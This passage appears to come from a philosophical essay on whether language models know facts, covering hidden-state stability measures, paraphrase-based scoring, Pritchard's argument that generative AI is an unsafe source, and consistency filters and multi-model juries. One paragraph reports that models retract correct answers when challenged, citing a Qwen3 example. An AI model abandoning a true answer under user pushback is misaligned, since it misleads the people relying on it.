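A fact scores 1 if its state doesn't move, and 0.5 if its state moves as far as the typical distance between two different facts. The second measure, knowledge topology stability (KTS), applies to a group of facts, such as people's native languages. It ranks the distances between the facts and checks whether the ranking stays the same when the questions change.

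To see whether these measures predict errors, Shi and colleagues took the questions that a model had answered correctly in the original wording. They set aside one type of variant, calculated stability from the others, and looked at accuracy on the type they had set aside. These are the combined results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Measure | Accuracy, high stability | Accuracy, low stability |
|---|---|---|
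| LSS | 83.8% | 66.3% |
| KTS | 90.1% | 65.8% |

The gaps are large, but they probably overstate how much we learn from looking inside the model. KTS compares groups of facts, and some groups may be easier than others. Shi and colleagues also added their measures to a predictor that already used features of the model's output. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, adding LSS raised the predictor's AUROC only from 0.715 to 0.717, and adding both measures raised it to 0.733.

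A second study, *Evaluating Latent Knowledge Stability in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. It tested 15 models that can process images, using 19,452 facts about plants, animals and landmarks. Each fact became a question with a photograph and four possible answers. The researchers varied each question in five ways, by paraphrasing it, translating it, reordering the answers, or replacing the photograph with one taken from closer up or from further away.

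The margin retention score (MRS) estimates how much of the lead that the first answer had over its rivals is lost when the hidden state changes. If the answer was 4 points ahead of its only serious rival and the change costs it 1 point, the loss is 0.25 and the score is 1 ÷ 1.25, or 0.8. The other measure, support-structure stability (KSS), is more relevant to bases. It splits the hidden state into 64 blocks and estimates how strongly each block favours the correct answer over its closest rival. It then compares these estimates before and after the change:

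KSS = 2 × (sum of the smaller value for each block) ÷ (sum of all the values)

Suppose there are only two blocks, and their support is 6 and 2 for the original question and 2 and 6 for the variant. The total is 8 both times, but KSS is 2 × (2 + 2) ÷ 16, or 0.5, because the support is divided differently between the blocks.

Shi and colleagues again compared questions in the most and least stable quarters on a type of variant left out of the calculation. For DeepSeek-VL-7B, accuracy was 18.0 points higher in the stable quarter by MRS and 13.5 points higher by KSS. The KSS gap was unusually large for that model, as the average over all 15 models was only 5.1 points. In a separate test, they matched high- and low-KSS items for confidence and disturbed the images at random up to 16 times. After one disturbance, 99.1% of the high-KSS items and 96.9% of the low-KSS items were still correct. Through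 all 16, 97.7% of the high-KSS items and 89.3% of the low-KSS items stayed correct.

For four of the models, the researchers also looked only at cases where the model had identified the subject in all three photographs. These models still changed their answers from one photograph to another between 3.0% and 6.7% of the time. Failing to recognize the subject can't explain those flips, though some other difference in basis might.

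### What similar states show about a shared basis

High internal stability may not show that a model answers all the variants on the same basis. The October study measures states near the end of the process, and by then they may reflect little more than the answer itself. In one experiment, Shi and colleagues replaced the hidden state of a variant with the state from either the original question about the same fact or a question about a different fact of the same kind. In the last quarter of the layers, the model gave the right answer 87% of the time with the first replacement and 7% with the second. Between 40% and 50% of the way through the layers, the figures were 38% and 36%.

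So the model's late-layer state at the end of the question largely determines its answer. Someone who writes "Sweden" because she has read a biography makes the same pen movements as someone who guesses it from a surname. When Saynova and colleagues separated recall from rules of thumb, the components that distinguished them were in the middle layers, where the model processes the subject's name. LSS is measured in later layers, at the end of the question. Two answers could therefore both have a high LSS even if one came from recall and the other from a guess.

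Different states don't prove that the bases are different, either. On factual questions, Qwen2.5-7B had an average LSS of 0.407, which implies that D averaged at least 1.46. A fact's state typically moved further between variants than the usual distance between two different facts. But the model still answered 81.4% of the factual questions correctly, so it would be rash to say that it used a new basis every time.

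KSS comes closer to comparing how a model reaches its answers, because it depends on where the support for an answer comes from. LLaVA-1.5-13B correctly placed a museum in Brisbane both when the question was paraphrased and when the photograph was taken from closer up, and the correct answer's lead barely shrank. Yet KSS was 0.97 for the paraphrase and 0.43 for the closer photograph. When Shi and colleagues assigned the state's numbers to the 64 blocks at random, however, KSS ranked the items almost as before, so the blocks are not 64 mechanisms and each is probably just a convenient slice of the state.

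The correlation between unstable states and errors also fits two opposite views of safety. Suppose a model answers a question correctly but gets a reworded version wrong, and its hidden state moves a long way when the wording changes. Someone who describes bases broadly will say that the model has a single, fragile way of answering, so the error makes its correct answer unsafe. On a finer description, the large movement shows a change of basis, and the error doesn't count against the safety of the correct answer. But errors are most common where states move most, so describing bases finely means discounting errors just where the model is least reliable.

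Internal measures could still help if testers fixed a rule in advance. They might count two answers as having similar bases if the model's middle-layer states, at the words that name the subject, are within a certain distance of each other. It would then be hard to dismiss a false answer within that distance as having a different basis. Choosing the distance would still take judgement, but testers couldn't change it after seeing which answers were wrong.

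### Does one right answer show that the model knows?

Faghih and colleagues start from the correct answers instead of the errors. They take a correct answer to a single variant of a question as strong evidence that a model has the relevant knowledge, even if it gets all the other variants wrong. They argue that lucky guesses are rare when a model has to write its own answer. Someone who knows only that the capital of France is a city still has thousands of names to choose from.

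This makes a big difference to the scores. GPT-4o answered 19.8% of the SimpleQA questions correctly in the original wording, 7.6% in every wording, and 31.0% in at least one. GPT-4.1 answered 25.0% correctly in every wording and 49.2% in at least one.

The number of possible answers is a poor guide to the chance of a lucky guess, because nobody guesses evenly among them. Someone guessing a capital will try the famous cities first. And even a small chance grows with the number of attempts. If a guess has a chance g of being right and a model makes k independent guesses, the chance that at least one is right is

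1 − (1 − g)^k

With a 2% chance per guess, the chance of at least one correct answer in nine guesses is about 17%. GPT-4o answered at least one paraphrase correctly for 16.3% of the SimpleQA questions that it hadn't answered correctly at first. Lucky guesses at a 2% rate can't explain that whole figure, because GPT-4o declined too often to have made nine guesses at each question, and repeated guesses are not independent. But the calculation shows that "at least one" is a much easier standard to meet with nine wordings than with two.

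The paper's tables allow a better test. The smallest Qwen3 models knew almost none of the SimpleQA answers but often answered anyway when step-by-step reasoning was switched on, so their success rate gives an idea of how often guessing succeeds on these questions. The 1.7-billion-parameter version attempted about 78% of the variants and was right at least once on only 4.7% of the questions. The 0.6-billion-parameter version attempted a little over half and was right at least once on 1.2%. Some of those correct answers may have been known rather than guessed. Lucky guesses are evidently rare on SimpleQA, as Faghih and colleagues say, and can account for only a small part of GPT-4o's 31.0%.

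Educated guessing is harder to rule out. A larger model has learned more about which names, dates and places tend to go together, so it guesses better than a small model. For a question about someone's native language, a surname may narrow thousands of possible answers to one or two. On TruthfulQA, where common sense often points to an acceptable answer, even the 0.6-billion-parameter model without reasoning was right on 20.4% of the questions in their original wording and right at least once on 43.1%. One correct variant on TruthfulQA is therefore weak evidence that the model had learned the fact.

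The "at least one" score is also the most vulnerable to mistakes in the test, because one paraphrase that gives away the answer, or one generous grade, is enough to earn credit. Human checkers disagreed with the automatic verdicts on about 3% of the SimpleQA paraphrases. If 3% of paraphrases are faulty and each question has eight, roughly one question in five has at least one faulty paraphrase, though few of these faults would make the question easier.

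### Having a fact and knowing it when asked

If GPT-4o learned most of the facts that it can produce in at least one wording, then in one sense it has those facts. People have facts in this sense too. In *Knowledge—By Examples*, Colin Radford (1966) describes Jean, a French-Canadian who insists that he knows no English history. A friend quizzes him anyway. Jean thinks he is guessing, and he gets some dates wrong but several right, including Elizabeth I's death in 1603. He once learned these dates but has forgotten that he did. Radford concludes that Jean knows when Elizabeth died. Many philosophers disagree, partly because Jean doesn't seem to believe his own answer.

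The argument from rare guesses would apply to Jean. He could hardly have hit on 1603 by chance, so the date must have been somewhere in his memory. But if he might just as easily have said 1601, he was still lucky that the right date came to mind when his friend asked. The safety condition is about this kind of luck, which the rarity of blind guesses doesn't rule out.

Faghih and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that different wordings may trigger different "retrieval paths" in a model that has stored the fact. If they are right, this explains why a model can store a fact and still fail to produce it. It would also help anyone who describes bases finely, since two retrieval paths could be two bases, and an error on one would not count against a correct answer on the other. But a user can't see which path a question will trigger, so she may get an answer that is safe on this description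 and have no way to tell it from an unsafe one.

Which reading matters depends on why someone is asking:

| Reading | What counts as evidence | GPT-4o on SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| The model has stored the fact | a correct answer in at least one wording | 31.0% |
| The model knows the answer to the question as asked | a correct answer, with no false answer in a close case on a similar basis | at most 19.8% |
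| The model produces the answer however one asks | correct answers in every wording | 7.6% |

A company that has tried to remove someone's home address from a model should care about the figure in the first row. If one wording in ten still brings out the address, the removal has failed, even though the other nine wordings don't bring it out. Researchers who want to improve a model also need that figure, because recovering a stored fact may require a different method from teaching a new one.

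A person who asks a question once and acts on the answer needs the second row. If safety is necessary for knowledge, the model can know the answer it gives her even if it would have declined to answer another wording, or would have made a mistake under a wording so strange that the case is remote or the basis quite different. A false answer to a wording she might just as well have typed is much harder to excuse. A tester who wants to excuse it should be able to point to a difference in how the model reached the two answers, other than the fact that one of them was wrong.

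## Pritchard's argument that generative AI is an unsafe source

Someone who asks a model one question and acts on the answer forms a belief of her own, and we can ask whether that belief is knowledge without settling what the model knows. Pritchard argues in *Generative AI is untrustworthy* (*Synthese*, August 2026) that such a belief isn't knowledge if her only basis for it is the model's answer.

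### From parachutes to chatbots

Pritchard accepts that generative AI is usually right. His argument is about how easily it could be wrong, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. To trust a source of information is, at the very least, to rely on it.
2. It is appropriate to rely on something only if it could not easily let you down.
3. A source of information lets you down when it gives you a falsehood.
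4. Generative AI could easily give you a falsehood.
5. So generative AI is not trustworthy.
6. To know something, you must believe it on a basis that could not easily have led you to a false belief.
7. If you believe something only because generative AI produced it, your basis could easily have led you to a false belief.
8. So trusting generative AI is not a route to knowledge.

The second premise depends on an example. A parachute opens 99% of the time, but because of a design flaw, it nearly fails whenever someone pulls the cord. Pritchard calls it reliable but unsafe, and thinks nobody should trust it. He adds that skydivers carry a reserve even though the main parachute seldom fails, because both could not easily fail together. The sixth premise is the safety condition, which he supports with the familiar example of the lottery ticket and the newspaper.

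### Hallucinations, retractions and pixels

Pritchard's evidence for the fourth premise is mostly the errors called hallucinations, such as references to sources that don't exist. When a user points one out, the model usually admits the error at once, which Pritchard takes as a sign that it was neither confused nor trying to deceive. He concludes that generative AI is fundamentally unconcerned with truth. It tends to produce truths because it imitates people who care about them, but it can easily produce falsehoods too.

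The retractions are weaker evidence than they appear, because models also retract true answers when challenged. Qwen3-30B, for example, changed its correct answer, Marcelo Viana, to Jacob Palis. A model that retracts both right and wrong answers may simply be following the most recent message.

Pritchard also mentions pairs of images that look identical to a person, where the AI describes one correctly and gets the other completely wrong. The 2019 study he cites was about networks that sort pictures into categories, and the researchers had searched for the one pixel that would cause an error. The altered picture is a very close case if closeness is judged by similarity, but it is remote if closeness depends on likelihood of use, since hardly anyone uploads a picture doctored in this way.

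A larger difficulty is that Pritchard treats generative AI as a single source. If the basis of a user's belief is "generative AI said so", then a model's errors about the birth dates of minor artists count against the safety of believing its answer that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Pritchard describes newspapers more narrowly. His example is a respected paper printing lottery results, and "I read it in a newspaper" would be a much less safe basis. A defender of AI could likewise describe the basis as, say, a particular model's answers about capital cities. Pritchard could reply that hallucinations occur on unexpected topics, so users can't tell in advance which topics are safe. That is a claim about how errors are distributed, and his paper gives no error rates for any model or topic.

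Nobody seems to have published a reply to Pritchard's argument yet. His companion paper, *AI and Bullshit* (2026), cites an earlier article by Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp as opposing his claim that we should judge AI only by whether we can rely on it, never by whether it is trustworthy in the way a person can be. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) had already asked how a reader should decide whether to believe a chatbot, and argued that the strategies we use with more familiar sources leave us with a new problem.

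### The model, the user and the system

Pritchard denies that the model itself knows anything. He holds that generative AI doesn't understand the sentences it produces, so it has no beliefs, and knowledge requires belief. If he is right, the working assumption that a model's answers express beliefs is false, and no stability score could show that a model knows something.

A user can gain knowledge from a source that has no beliefs, as people do when they read a thermometer. Pritchard discusses Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist who teaches evolution well without believing it. He thinks the teacher betrays her pupils' trust, but also that they can and should rely on what she tells them. In his view, an audience can't gain knowledge from a source that could easily be wrong.

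A model that is unsafe on its own might be part of a safe system, because a company can put a search engine, a collection of documents or a filter around it. Pritchard mentions a similar case, in which a slapdash tax adviser's boss regularly audits his work. A client who knows about the audits has good reason to rely on the adviser without trusting him. Pritchard's view leaves room for such systems, since he says that users can gain knowledge with the help of generative AI if they combine it with "independent epistemic support", and that AI could become trustworthy if developers fixed whatever makes it unsafe.

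### Withholding the answers that change

One candidate for such a fix puts answer stability to work. The system puts several variants of each question to the model, gives the user the answer if all the replies agree, and otherwise declines. Imagine 100 questions in five wordings each:

| | Right as first asked | Wrong as first asked |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer in all five wordings | 70 | 8 |
| Answer changes | 10 | 12 |

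Without the filter, the user gets 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong. With it, she gets 78 answers, of which eight are wrong, and no answer to the other 22 questions. The error rate falls from 20% to about 10%. The remaining errors are all stable, because a wrong answer gets through only if the model gives it five times. Using more wordings might catch another error, but it would also remove some right answers. If 20 wordings left 56 right answers and seven wrong ones, the user would see fewer errors, but the error rate would rise to 11%.

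The filter deals with part of Pritchard's complaint by removing the ten right answers that change under rewording. These are like his faulty parachute, which comes close to failing every time. The 70 right answers that get through are not, as far as we can tell from the five wordings. The user is more like a skydiver choosing from 78 parachutes, of which 70 are sound and eight are sewn shut. If she picks a sound one, that parachute doesn't put her in danger, but she could easily have picked one that was sewn shut. Since Pritchard counts errors about neighbouring propositions when judging whether a belief is safe, her true belief that this one will open is still unsafe.

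Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, tried a filter of this kind on 1,700 difficult multiple-choice questions, some from law examinations. They presented each question with its options in eight different orders. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, set to reason only briefly, got about 485 questions wrong in the original order. It chose the same option all eight times on 80.9% of the questions, and 78.5% of those choices were right. Keeping only those answers would have cut the number of wrong answers to about 296. It would also have left about 325 questions unanswered, including about 135 that the model had first answered correctly.

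The other five text-writing models were unanimous less often, on 35.0% to 76.5% of the questions, but again about a fifth of their unanimous answers were wrong. GLM-5.3-Flash would have declined nearly two thirds of the questions and still been wrong in 18% of its replies.

Repeating a question unchanged can fail to filter out any errors. Song and colleagues also tested models that pick an option directly instead of writing an answer. One of these, AutoTrust-JEV-27B-v1.1, made the same choice in all eight repetitions of every question, so repetition would have caught none of its 887 errors. Reordering the options would have reduced the errors to about 459 but left 36% of the questions unanswered.

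### Asking four models instead of one

A model's repeated answers tend to go wrong together. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), errors in repeated runs of one model had an average correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.47 for errors by models from different companies. Liu therefore had four models from different companies answer each question once and examined the questions on which all four agreed. The table gives the results for three of Liu's seven tests, along with those for GPT-6.1-sol. The counts come from the published percentages. For the four models, an error without a filter means that the group's most common answer was wrong.

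| Who answers, and the test | Questions | Errors without a filter | Questions left unanswered | Errors that remain | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol, knowledge and law | 1,700 | 485 | 325 | 296 | 21.5% |
| Four models, MATH-500 | 500 | 22 | 75 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Four models, GPQA Diamond | 198 | 125 | 172 | 6 | 23% |
| Four models, MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 1,000 | 542 | 520 | 143 | 30% |

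The filter works very well for mathematics. On the GPQA science questions it removes nearly all the errors, but mainly by withholding answers, and nearly a quarter of the few answers left are wrong. Liu checked these six errors by hand and found that two were right answers in an unexpected format. In one of the real errors, all four models set up the problem in the same way and calculated that a particle in an accelerator makes 2,500 revolutions, when the answer is 3,536.

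Liu gives a formula for how often a group of M models will agree on a wrong answer:

rate of shared errors = s^M × the average of (1 − p)^M over all questions

Let p be the chance that a model gets a particular question right, and s the chance that a model which is wrong gives the most tempting wrong answer. Suppose four models have s = 0.5, and half the questions are easy (p = 1) and half are hard (p = 0.2). The average of (1 − p)⁴ is then about 0.2, and the models will share an error on about 1.3% of the questions. If every question were equally hard, with the same overall accuracy of 60%, they would share an error on only 0.16%. So multiplying the models' average error rates together, as if they failed independently, can badly underestimate how often they will all be wrong at once.

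Errors can overlap far more than this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly.

### Would agreement satisfy Pritchard?

Pritchard doesn't discuss filters, but his text supports part of an answer. A reserve parachute makes a skydiver safe because it would open if the main one failed. If the same fault would jam both, the reserve adds no safety. Stable errors are similar, because the model gets every variant of the question wrong along with the original. It is also hard to see how agreement among a model's answers could count as independent support when they all come from the same weights. Treating it as independent would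 be like the man in Wittgenstein's example who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true.

Four models from different companies are more independent than one, though they have learned from much of the same text. A document that the system looks up is more independent still. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a system for research groups that answers from a collection of documents or abstains. In one comparison, the bare model answered 84.4% of questions, and 51.8% of its answers were wrong. The system answered 62.8%, and 10.4% of its answers were wrong. Per 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 44 to about seven. The experiments on agreement and on documents used different questions, so the figures don't show that documents always beat agreement. But a document can correct a stable error that checking for agreement would leave in place.

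Pritchard doesn't say when a filtered system would be safe enough. When the four models agreed on an answer in MATH-500, they were right 99.5% of the time, but he rejects a parachute with a 99% success rate, so a high percentage alone would not persuade him. He would presumably ask whether a user could easily have run into one of the two errors. A user who typed in a random problem from the same collection could easily have done so. The case for calling the system safe would be stronger if those two problems were of an unusual kind that users rarely ask about.

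### When the user doesn't know about the filter

Most people who use such a system would not know that it compares answers before replying. Goldberg (2005), in *Testimonial knowledge through unsafe testimony*, describes a relevant case. Frank throws away his leftover milk every morning but leaves the empty carton in the fridge until noon. Today he forgot to empty it. His sister Mary sees the carton and tells her son Sonny that there is milk, which is true but might easily have been false. Frank is in the room, however, and would have corrected her if she had been wrong. Goldberg thinks Sonny's belief is therefore safe, even though Mary's statement isn't and Sonny isn't relying on Frank.

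Lackey objects that Frank would have spoken up only after Sonny had formed his belief, so the belief was unsafe for a moment. Madison replies in *On The Possibility of Knowledge Through Unsafe Testimony* that if Frank's presence protects Sonny's belief, it also protects Mary's statement, because she would have withdrawn it. Lackey's objection doesn't apply to the filter, which operates before the user reads anything.

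Madison also discusses an example from Charlie Pelling that is closer to the filter. Fred, a farmer, hears a rustle in the bushes and shouts that Randy is trespassing. It could easily have been an animal, but it is Randy. Fred's voice doesn't carry as far as the edge of his land, so if Randy can hear the accusation, it must be true. Pelling concludes that Randy gets a safe belief from an unsafe statement. Madison replies that the belief is safe only if we count the two men's positions and the loudness of Fred's voice as part of its basis, in which case it doesn't rest on Fred's word alone.

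On either view, Randy doesn't have to know how far the voice carries. Safety depends on what would happen in the close cases, whatever the believer thinks about them. So if a filter stopped nearly all false answers, the beliefs of a user who didn't know about it could be safe. Learning about the filter also wouldn't remove any of the eight errors in the example of 100 questions. A user who asked all five wordings herself, and believed only the answers that agreed, would have the same eight errors.

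Pritchard never says that someone who relies on a well-checked source must know about the checks, and his examples differ on this point. The client knows that the tax adviser's boss checks the adviser's work, and the careful user of AI looks for errors herself. But Pritchard credits the newspaper's readers with knowledge because its staff go to great lengths to print the right numbers, and he doesn't add that readers must know about this.

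A user's awareness of the filter may still matter indirectly. Suppose she believes whatever chatbot happens to be open on her phone, and today's has an excellent filter. She could easily have opened one without a filter and believed a false answer. Her belief is unsafe if its basis is "what a chatbot says", but if its basis is "what this system says", the other chatbot is irrelevant. A user who chose the system for its filter is in a stronger position, since she would not so easily have believed the other one.
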